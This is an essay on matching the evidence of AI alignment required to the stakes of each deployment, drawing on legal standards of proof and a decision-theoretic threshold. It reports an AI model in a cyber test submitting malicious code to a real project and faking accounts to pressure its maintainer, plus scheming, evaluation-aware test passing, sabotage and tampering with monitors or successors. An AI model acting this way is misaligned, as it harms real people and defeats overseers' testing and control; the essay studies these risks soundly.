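# Matching the required evidence of alignment to the stakes of deployment

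## The deployment decision and the terms of proof

An AI developer that has trained a new model must decide whether to deploy it, and for what. That decision depends partly on the model's alignment, which is its tendency to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, including when nobody is observing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, uses a similar definition. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably does what people intend and keeps within the limits they set.

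Developers cannot measure a model's alignment directly. They train the model towards the behaviour they want, test it, and infer from the results how it will behave once deployed. That inference can be wrong, and according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) will always behave as intended. So somebody has to judge when the evidence is good enough to deploy a model. Courts and doctors face the same kind of judgement, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from the law.

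### What a developer decides

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. External deployment gives customers or the public access to a model. Internal deployment means using the model inside the company that built it, for instance to write the company's own code, and often happens long before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives each stage its own main task: containing the model in an isolated computing environment during research, testing its alignment and monitoring it closely during internal deployment, and guarding against misuse and misalignment at scale during external deployment.

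Internal deployment carries its own risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists two in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026): a misaligned model might set up a rogue deployment within the company or tamper with the model that will succeed it. Less serious problems have already occurred. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access.

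Some people therefore want developers to meet a formal requirement before using a model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer register each version of a model with an auditor, then wait a fixed period, 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later, before using it for anything except safety testing. Developers can face the same sort of decision even earlier, before a training run. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

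Who decides whether to deploy a model depends on the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework commits the company not to deploy its more dangerous models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the framework was under revision, so these details may change. OpenAI will still need to explain what "sufficiently" means in any replacement.

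### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a model is either aligned or misaligned for a given use, and the developer either deploys it or holds it back. (In reality, alignment comes in degrees, and there are many options between full release and none.) The developer can then err in two ways, by deploying a misaligned model or by holding back an aligned one.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates what the first error could involve. UK AISI was testing the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI reports that in the worst case it submitted malicious code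 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The incident shows that a capable model can do such things, but 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often they would happen in ordinary use, because this was a test with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

The harm from holding back an aligned model is harder to see, because incident reports don't cover work that was never done. People go without help they could have had, research slows down (including research on safety), and a less careful competitor may deploy a model first.

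In *Burden of proof*, the legal scholar Kaplow calls the corresponding errors in court mistakes of commission and mistakes of omission, and points out that medicine has them too. A doctor can operate on a patient who did not need surgery or fail to operate on one who did. Kaplow thinks it would be absurd to decide whether to operate by a maxim such as "better ten patients go untreated than one undergo needless surgery". A doctor would want to know how likely the disease is, how much the treatment helps patients who have it, and how much it hurts those who do not.

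With a fixed body of evidence, a developer that demands stronger proof of alignment before deploying will usually release fewer misaligned models but leave more aligned ones unused. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather, and the developer has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### Burdens, presumptions and standards

"Burden of proof" can refer to two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence for a question to be considered at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is balanced. Legal writers disagree about which of these "burden of proof" means. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions* (1980) defines it as the duty to establish a required degree of belief, which is the burden of persuasion. In the article *Burdens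 of Proof in Civil Litigation*, it corresponds to the burden of production.

A developer that asked to deploy a model without having run any alignment tests would fail to meet the burden of production, and there would be no evidence to weigh. The burden of persuasion matters later, when evidence has been produced but does not clearly favour either side.

Who bears the burden of persuasion can decide a close case, as the US Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005) shows. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan his school district offered and wanted the district to pay for private schooling instead. After a three-day hearing, the administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then assigned the burden to the district. Though nothing about the boy or the plan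 had changed, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents because they were seeking relief. O'Connor, writing for the majority, added that very few cases of this kind end in an exact tie. It is much less clear that ties would be so rare with evidence about AI models, for reasons discussed below.

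A presumption is something the decision-maker takes as true until enough evidence comes in against it. Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production* explains that a presumption's immediate effect is to shift the duty of bringing evidence on the presumed fact. A decision-maker could presume an AI model either safe or unsafe. Buhl and colleagues favour the safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, which starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe unless the argument convincingly shows otherwise. The rival approach presumes a model safe unless testers find something wrong with it. If testers look and find nothing, the rival approach lets the developer deploy, while the safety case approach still requires the developer to explain why finding no problems is good evidence that the model is safe.

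The remaining term, the standard of proof, is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker accepts a claim and acts on it. *Addington v. Texas* (Burger, 1979), another Supreme Court opinion, describes a standard of proof as a way of dividing the risk of error between the two sides, and sets out the three standards that American law uses.

- *Preponderance of the evidence* requires that the claim be more likely true than not. It governs ordinary disputes over money, where the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally.
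- *Clear and convincing evidence* asks for more than that. Courts use it when a mistake would cost someone more than money, as in allegations of fraud or in deportation cases.
- *Beyond a reasonable doubt* applies to criminal convictions. Society takes almost the whole risk of error on itself, and accepts that some guilty people will go free.

Burger had to choose among these standards of proof for a man whose mother had petitioned a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He rejected preponderance because a wrongful commitment could injure the man far more than a wrongful release would harm the state. He also rejected reasonable doubt. Psychiatric diagnosis rests on interpretation, and Burger doubted that anyone could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Requiring such proof might keep many patients from care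 they badly needed, so he settled on the middle standard. Alignment is a fairly similar case, since experts must also predict future conduct from a limited record of past conduct, and a very strict standard might be impossible to meet with the available evidence.

The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof, and a strict standard is cautious only when the developer bears the burden. If critics had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model was misaligned, the developer could deploy almost anything. The legal standards don't translate neatly into probabilities, except for preponderance of the evidence, which means more than 50%. A standard stated as a minimum probability is called a proof threshold, and decision theory has a formula for deriving one from how harmful it would be to deploy a misaligned model or withhold an aligned one.

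### Why evidence of alignment is often ambiguous

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers several ways developers look for misalignment, including fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which people try hard to expose bad behaviour. Most of these methods record how a model behaved, but a model may behave well in a test either because it is aligned and behaves well generally, or because it is misaligned and recognises the test.

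A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI researchers have written that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models, and peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that one model cheated much less often after a line in its instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The most worrying possibility is a scheming AI, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model would have a strong incentive to do well in tests.

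Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. If a misaligned model would pass a test nearly as often as an aligned one, a pass is only weak evidence of alignment. Such evidence is ambiguous, and running the same test many more times does not resolve the ambiguity.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) set out methods for assessing whether models reliably follow intended goals. They tested four leading models as coding assistants within an AI lab to see whether the models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. This is evidence that the models don't sabotage research whenever they can. It is much weaker evidence that they wouldn't do so when confident of escaping notice, because a model with that disposition would also have avoided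 sabotage if it suspected a test.

Experts examining the same incident can disagree about why a model behaves well. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about the reason. The improvement could have come from better training or from the newer models knowing they were being evaluated.

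Bad behaviour can be ambiguous as well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people. If it really believed this, it might have spared real ones. But its justifications for the belief were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway, which seems right.

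Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often voiced a mistaken idea of what the test was for. So a developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking every test result down by a standard amount.

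### One model, three uses

Suppose three teams want to use a developer's new model, and the developer has one file of evidence about it. The model has behaved well in nearly every alignment test, but it has also shown signs of recognising some of them.

One team wants to offer the model to the public as a chat assistant with no tools. It can only produce text, and a person has to act on that text before anything happens. If the model is misaligned, it could still mislead a great many people.

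Another team wants a coding agent inside the company with the same access as an employee. The agent would read and change the company's code, run programs and use internal systems, often with nobody checking each step. An aligned model would save the engineers a great deal of work, but a misaligned one could plant flaws in the code or weaken the software that monitors it.

A third team wants the model to direct AI research. It would choose which experiments to run, assign tasks to other agents and interpret the results. This might speed up the whole field, including safety research, if the model is aligned. But a misaligned model could shape the company's next models and skew the results people would later use to judge whether those models were aligned.

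The chat assistant, the coding agent and the research director are the same model with the same weights, and the evidence about its alignment is the same. Should the standard of proof for "this model is aligned" still be higher for the coding agent than for the chat assistant, and higher again for the research director?

Kaplow gives a reason to doubt the common intuition that higher stakes call for stronger evidence of alignment. Multiplying the benefits and harms of a decision by the same factor does not change which is larger, and letting a model direct research offers larger benefits as well as larger dangers. If the standard should rise, the size of the increase also matters, since a small one might change no decisions and a large one might rule out every model that anyone knows how to test. Someone must also bear the burden of proof, either the developer, who would have to show that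 the model is aligned, or those who object, who would have to show that it is not. When the evidence is as ambiguous as it is here, that choice could settle the outcome.

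## Setting the proof threshold from the costs of error

The formula for a proof threshold comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. The formula compares a developer's gain from deploying an aligned model with its loss from deploying a misaligned one.

### Deriving the rule

A developer is choosing between deploying a model for some use now and waiting. Three quantities matter:

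- B is the gain from deploying now rather than waiting, if the model is aligned.
- L is the loss from deploying now rather than waiting, if the model is misaligned.
- p is the probability that the model is aligned, given all the developer's evidence.

B is usually much smaller than the total value of the model. If an aligned model would earn a billion dollars a year and waiting would delay deployment by a month, B is about 83 million dollars.

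A developer that deploys has a probability p of gaining B and a probability 1 − p of losing L. Waiting counts as zero, because B and L are both differences from waiting. So deploying has the higher expected value when

pB > (1 − p)L

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + B) > L, and dividing by L + B gives

p > L / (L + B)

The right-hand side is the proof threshold. If the loss and the gain are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the same as preponderance of the evidence. If the loss is ten times the gain, it is 10/11, or about 0.909. Only the ratio of L to B affects the threshold, so any unit works as long as both use it. The rule is equivalent to requiring that the odds of alignment, p to 1 − p, be better than L to B.

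John Kaplan (a different legal scholar from Kaplow) proposed this rule for jury verdicts in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives a version in which a jury should convict when P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di. Here P is the probability of guilt, Dg is how bad it would be to acquit a guilty person, and Di is how bad it would be to convict an innocent one. Solving for P gives P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), and the right-hand side equals L/(L + B) if we write L for Di and B for Dg. Deploying a misaligned model corresponds to convicting an innocent person, and holding back an aligned model corresponds to acquitting a guilty one.

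Legal writers usually take their cost ratio from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, Kaplan's formula gives a standard of proof of 91% (Jellema, 2025, *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*).

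Kaplan's critics complained that he considered only the two errors and ignored the value of correct verdicts. Jellema works through an example from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, who scored a correct conviction at 1, a correct acquittal at 0, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. Convicting a guilty person is then 2 points better than acquitting them, while acquitting an innocent person is 10 points better than convicting them, so the standard falls to 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable scores for correct verdicts give standards from 55% to 95%, even though a false conviction remains ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The deployment rule already includes the value of correct outcomes, because B and L each compare deploying with waiting. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives a threshold of the same form from all four outcomes.

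### The three uses compared

Suppose the harm from a misaligned model would be ten times the benefit from an aligned one for a chat assistant, a thousand times for a coding agent, and a hundred thousand times for a research director. These ratios are made up, but they show how quickly the required evidence can grow.

| Use | L/B | p must exceed | Tolerable chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
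| Chat assistant without tools | 10 | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| Coding agent with an employee's access | 1,000 | 0.999 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Director of AI research | 100,000 | 0.99999 | about 1 in 100,000 |

If the developer's evidence makes it 99% confident that the model is aligned, it should deploy the chat assistant, which has an expected value of 0.99B − 0.01 × 10B, or 0.89B. It should not deploy the coding agent or the research director, which have expected values of −9.01B and about −999B. The research director's threshold of 0.99999 allows only a hundredth as much risk of misalignment as the coding agent's threshold of 0.999.

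So the same model can be aligned enough for one job and not for another. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, without assuming that a model is simply aligned or misaligned. They ask when a person should delegate decisions to an AI whose beliefs and values may differ from the person's own. Delegating every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating a particular kind can make sense despite a good deal of misalignment if the AI is competent enough to make up for it. For example, people already delegate to financial advisers, even though the advisers charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

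### Whether more capability raises the threshold

The formula supports Kaplow's doubt that higher stakes alone call for stronger evidence. If a more capable model multiplies both B and L by some factor k, the threshold becomes kL/(kL + kB). The k cancels, leaving the original threshold of L/(L + B).

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, find a similar result in a model of medical treatment. A designer decides what information about patients to give an AI without knowing whether it wants to help or harm them. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that picks out 1% of all patients. At best, an aligned AI gets that 1% treated correctly. At worst, a misaligned AI gets them treated unnecessarily. Revealing more lets the AI influence more patients, which improves the best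 case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate. With these payoffs, a designer who weighs the two cases by their probabilities should reveal the information only if the AI is more likely to be aligned than not, whether it would influence 1% of patients or 20%.

The constant rate holds only when the designer already knows that most patients in a group need treatment or that most don't. Otherwise the AI has more ways to lie. In another of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, 40% of patients need treatment, and an attribute splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%. An aligned AI can identify the 40% who need treatment. A misaligned AI can persuade the designer to treat the other 60%, none of whom need it, without contradicting anything the designer knows. The potential loss from a misaligned AI (0.6) is now larger than the potential gain from an aligned one (0.4), so the threshold rises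 from 0.5 to 0.6.

Greater capability could shift the balance between L and B in the same way. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable AI not only makes better decisions about the same problems but also has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and gets into situations they would not face. If these new options are mostly useful for doing harm, L grows faster than B. If they are mostly useful for curing diseases or fixing security flaws, B may grow faster and the threshold should fall.

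Irreversible harm gives a better reason to expect losses to outgrow gains. Suppose waiting would take six months and an aligned model would produce one unit of benefit a month, so B is 6. A misaligned model would do ten units of harm a month. If the developer noticed and stopped the harm within six months, L would be 60 and the threshold 0.909. If nobody could stop the harm and it continued for fifty years, L would be 6,000 and the threshold 0.999.

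Doubling both monthly figures leaves each of these thresholds unchanged, so even when harm is irreversible, the threshold does not rise with every gain in capability. It jumps when a model can do permanent damage where an earlier model could have done only temporary damage. That seems quite likely as models improve, since a model that can disable its monitoring or influence its successors can make its own mistakes hard to correct. By contrast, waiting usually loses only the benefits the model would have provided during the delay.

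Delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient during a six-month wait, and these belong in B. American courts similarly consider the harm to both sides. Kaplow notes that someone who asks for a permanent injunction must show an irreparable injury, but the court also considers the hardship to the other side and the public interest. Treating some catastrophe as infinitely bad would also be a mistake, because the threshold would then be 1 and no evidence could justify deploying a model that had any chance of causing it.

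### Who should judge the costs

The formula makes the standard of proof depend partly on how bad each error would be, which is a question of values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face this question whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

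If Rudner is right, an evaluator who reports that a model "is aligned" has already judged how bad being wrong would be. The company's leaders might take the report for a purely technical finding and never learn what that judgement was.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let whoever has to act decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Testers find no active virus in a sample, which gives some probability that the whole batch is safe. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children. The hypothesis that the vaccine contains no active virus is the same in both cases and doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. Wrongly accepting it therefore has no single level of harm, because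 the harm depends on what someone then does with the vaccine.

The three uses of the model fit Jeffrey's account well, because the evaluator can compare a single probability of alignment with a different threshold for each use. An evaluator who had to accept or reject "this model is aligned" once for all three would either block a chat assistant that was good enough or approve the model as a research director on weak evidence.

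Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and so has made a value judgement anyway. This seems only partly convincing. An evaluator can report a probability without deciding how bad a rogue research director would be, but must still decide when to stop testing and how to present the result. If the evaluator's estimate is 0.9985 and the report says "over 99%", the rounding makes no difference for the chat assistant, but it hides that the coding agent has just missed its threshold. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, based partly on the form in which they have to communicate their results.

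Developers can get most of the benefit of Jeffrey's division of labour without settling the philosophical dispute. The evaluators would report a probability or a range, along with the main choices behind it. Someone else would state L and B openly and compare the probability with the threshold.

### Estimating the ratio

One objection is that nobody knows the values of L and B. Estimating the harm from a misaligned research director means imagining events that have never happened, and reasonable people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

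A developer can apply the rule without an absolute scale of good and bad, because, as Jeffrey observes, a choice between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value. A rough range is often enough. If the ratio for the coding agent is between 300 and 3,000, the threshold is between about 0.9967 and 0.9997. A developer that is 95% confident of alignment should therefore wait if the ratio is anywhere in that range.

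A developer that sets a threshold without the formula is still making a judgement about how the loss compares with the gain. If it picks 95% because that sounds cautious, it is acting as though the loss were 19 times the gain, and if it picks 99%, as though the loss were 99 times the gain. Kaplow similarly thinks that if traditional legal standards are easier to apply than a standard based on consequences, it is because they ignore the effects that matter.

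A harder problem is estimating p, since the formula only specifies how high it should be. Courts seldom find out for certain which defendants were guilty, so they cannot measure how often trial evidence is misleading. Developers likewise have no list of past models known to be aligned or misaligned against which to check their tests. A claim of 99.9% confidence is especially hard to check, because only about one in a thousand such claims should be wrong.

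*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91% standard can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. People therefore also misread the cost ratio when they expect a threshold of 0.909 to lead a developer to hold back ten aligned models for every misaligned one it deploys. The table below compares three developers who each assess 100 models against this threshold, and whose probabilities are all accurate.

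| Developer's probabilities of alignment | Misaligned models deployed | Aligned models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 80 models, 0.5 for 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.95 for 20 models, 0.5 for 80 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.95 for all 100 models | 5 | 0 |

All three developers applied the rule correctly. Nobody could tell from their error counts whether the threshold was right, and adjusting it until the ratio of errors was ten to one would lead to worse decisions. DeKay thinks the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors, and that probability thresholds themselves are sound.

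### How the standard affects what developers build

The formula takes the model as given. Kaplow thinks this is the wrong way to set a standard of proof for most of the law, because the standard changes how people behave. The prospect of liability deters some people from doing harm, but it also discourages harmless and useful activity, because innocent people know that courts make mistakes. Kaplow would set the standard by balancing these two effects, and he finds that the result is almost unrelated to the probability that the particular defendant did wrong.

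Deployment decisions are closer to another kind of case Kaplow discusses, in which an official permits future conduct, for example by licensing a driver or approving a drug. Here he thinks the probability that the conduct will be harmful does matter, together with the size of the harms and benefits, and his analysis is very close to the formula above. An examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous materials than before giving them an ordinary licence.

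Even a permission requirement affects what people do before they apply. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, decide what research to fund knowing that they will need approval for any drug they develop. Kaplow calls these mixed cases and says the best standard for them is a weighted average of the two approaches.

A high proof threshold for AI deployment would probably change developers' behavior in both good and bad ways. A developer that knows it will need 99.9% confidence before using a coding agent might invest more in alignment research, or choose training methods that make the resulting model easier to check. It might also abandon a useful kind of model, or describe an AI that directs research as a coding agent in order to face a lower threshold. If a lax standard lets developers deploy models after little work on alignment, more of the models they put forward will be misaligned, and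 a good test result will be weaker evidence of alignment than before.

L and B for a single model don't include any of these effects. L/(L + B) still seems the right starting point for a developer deciding about a model it has already trained. A regulator setting a standard for the whole industry would have reason to set a different threshold, but it is hard to say whether it should be higher or lower. That depends on whether developers would respond mainly by doing better safety work or by getting around the rule.

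### Lower standards for graver dangers

A court that followed Kaplan's formula might convict suspected terrorists on weaker evidence than suspected shoplifters. Ross (2023) explains in *Criminal Proof* that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both get worse as crimes become more serious, but not necessarily at the same rate. Every legal system has a maximum punishment, so someone who kills a few people may receive the same sentence as someone who kills hundreds. Past that point, wrongful acquittals keep getting worse but wrongful convictions don't. High rates of reoffending have a similar effect, because a guilty person who goes free may attack someone else. If acquitting a guilty terrorist is twice as bad as convicting an innocent person, the formula sets the threshold for conviction at a one-third probability of guilt.

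Ross finds this unacceptable. He argues that a guilty verdict permits the community to blame the person and stop asking whether they did it, so the evidence must at least be strong enough for a rational observer to believe they are guilty. Above that minimum, he would let the standard rise with the severity of the punishment. The harm of convicting innocent people can justify a higher standard, but he would not lower the standard to avoid acquitting guilty people. Günther reaches a similar result using decision theory by counting only retributive justice and undeserved punishment, leaving out benefits such as deterrence. His threshold is s/(s + 1), where s measures the severity of the undeserved punishment. It never falls below one half, and on his illustrative scale it is 0.91 for a thirty-year murder sentence.

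In the closest parallel for AI, misalignment is the charge against a model. The deployment rule then implies that a developer should hold a model back whenever the probability of misalignment is more than B/(L + B). This threshold is about 0.00001 for the research director, so a very slight suspicion is enough to stop the most dangerous use, just as weak evidence would be enough to convict the terrorist. This is much easier to accept for a model than for a person, because holding back a model does not condemn anyone for a crime, and Ross's argument for a minimum standard depends on what it means to blame someone.

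More worryingly, the formula can justify deploying a model that is probably misaligned if the gains from deployment are large enough. A developer might believe they are that large because its model could speed up the search for a vaccine during a pandemic, or because a reckless competitor is about to release something worse. If B were ten times L, the threshold would be 1/11, and under the formula the developer should deploy a model that it thought was 90% likely to be misaligned.

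A developer could guard against this with an asymmetry like Ross's, in which larger losses raise the threshold but larger gains cannot push it below a fixed minimum. The justification would have to differ from his, and the best one is probably that developers estimate B themselves and profit from deploying, so they will be inclined to exaggerate how urgent deployment is. In a real emergency, the minimum could rule out the better choice. That risk seems worth accepting when the only evidence of an emergency is the developer's word, but less so when independent experts agree there is one.

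Criminal courts officially apply one standard of proof to everything from the theft of a chocolate bar to murder, but Ross favours a flexible one. Jurors may already be flexible in practice. Ross cites an analysis of more than 200,000 historical cases, which found that conviction rates rose markedly for crimes after the death penalty and penal transportation were abolished as punishments for them. Kaplan also thought that the required probability should vary with the crime, and even with the defendant, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes. But in a passage that DeKay quotes, the US Supreme Court held that courts must fix the standard in advance, so that both sides know how they will share the risk of error.

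Developers have another reason to fix their thresholds early, because a team that estimates L and B after seeing the test results can choose a ratio that lets its model pass. If the probability of alignment is 0.99, any ratio of L to B below 99 will justify deployment, and a team that had earlier put the ratio at 1,000 may find reasons to lower it to 90. A sensible compromise is to set a separate threshold for each class of use before testing begins. The thresholds can then vary with the consequences of error, but no one can adjust them to suit a particular model.

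## Grading the stakes of a deployment

To set thresholds before testing begins, a developer needs to sort deployments into tiers. Each tier groups uses whose possible losses are about the same size relative to their gains, so that one standard of proof can apply to all of them. Estimating L and B separately for every use would be slow and would give each team another chance to argue for a convenient figure.

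### What puts a deployment in a higher tier

Grading the stakes starts with capability, meaning what the model could do if it tried. A model that can't write working malware can't attack anyone with it, whatever its aims. The stakes also depend on access, meaning which files, tools and accounts the model can reach, and whether a person has to approve what it does with them.

The number of copies matters partly because all copies of a model have the same weights, so a hidden fault in one is a fault in all of them. A thousand engineers at a company would have different motives, so having one copy check another's work gives less protection than having one engineer check another's.

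Whether harm can be reversed depends largely on whether anyone notices it in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, treats irreversible sabotage as generally meaning sabotage that goes unnoticed.

A deployment also belongs in a higher tier if the model helps build its successors. In the near term, Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of later models and tamper with the evidence about their safety. The harm could continue after the company retires the model that caused it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive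 proposes going further, with legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human involvement (Amodei, 2026).

The three uses of the developer's new model compare as follows.

| | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Research director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the conversation | The same as an employee's | Experiments, computing power and other agents |
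| Copies | Perhaps millions of conversations | Hundreds or thousands | Few, but each directs many agents |
| Reversibility | Fair: the developer can withdraw the model, but not the advice people have already followed | Good if someone finds the damage | Poor, because later models may inherit the damage |
| Helps build successors | No | Sometimes, through training code | Yes |
| Tier | Low | High | Highest |

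The table omits capability because all three uses involve the same model. Their tiers differ only because of what the model can access and what it works on.

A model's access can affect the stakes more than its capability does. A developer might keep an older, weaker model as its coding agent and offer the new one only as a chat assistant. The weaker model could then delete a project, leak confidential files or plant a flaw in the monitoring software, while the stronger one would have to persuade someone to do these things. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings is consistent with this. It requires heavy reliance on the model and extensive access to sensitive assets, but only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

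The factors combine more like a product than a sum, because a model needs ability, access and time together to do serious harm. A scoring system that added up points could wrongly rate a highly capable model in a sealed test environment above a mediocre one with the passwords to the training cluster. A developer can move a deployment down a tier by cutting access, for instance by confining the coding agent to one project and having an engineer approve each change. This makes the agent less useful, but may reduce the possible harm by much more.

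Restricting a model's access works less well once the model can get more access for itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Such a model might break through the restrictions that justified a low tier. Graders should therefore consider the access it could obtain as well as the access its users intend it to have.

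### Assurance levels in engineering

Engineers have long matched their evidence to the severity of a failure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Regulators allow higher rates for less severe failures, up to about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. Since these are rates, the expected number of failures still grows with use. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would occur on average about once in twenty years, and in a fleet ten times as large, about once in two years.

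Nobody can establish a rate that low for software by running it, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Software also fails when it meets a situation that its designers got wrong, rather than by wearing out like a metal part. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore grades the work that developers must do to check their software. Its five levels depend on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. At Level A, where the result would be catastrophic, developers must meet 71 objectives, 30 of which need independent verification. At Level D, where the result would be minor, they must meet 26, and only 2 need independent verification. Higher levels also require harder tests. Level C testers must run every statement in the program at least once, while Level A testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

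IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown equipment, has four safety integrity levels. Higher levels require lower failure rates and stricter methods of design and testing. For a system in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour and the highest fewer than 10⁻⁸. One way to choose a level is to ask how bad the harm would be, how often people are in the danger area, and whether they could get out of the way. These questions are fairly close to asking about severity, access and reversibility for an AI model.

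*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes from aviation the principle that the evidence for a safety claim should be more stringent the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. Navaie calls this evidence-proportionality, but rejects aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ as a target for alignment because the field has no actuarial record of past failures and no well-defined set of ways to fail, and because the systems keep changing. The range of possible inputs is also effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can give a failure rate for all of them.

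Navaie seems right about this, and DO-178C suggests that a developer can set a demanding standard without setting a target failure rate. For its top tier, a developer could require an independent team to repeat every important alignment test and another to try to disprove the conclusions. Alignment research is far from meeting such a standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks.

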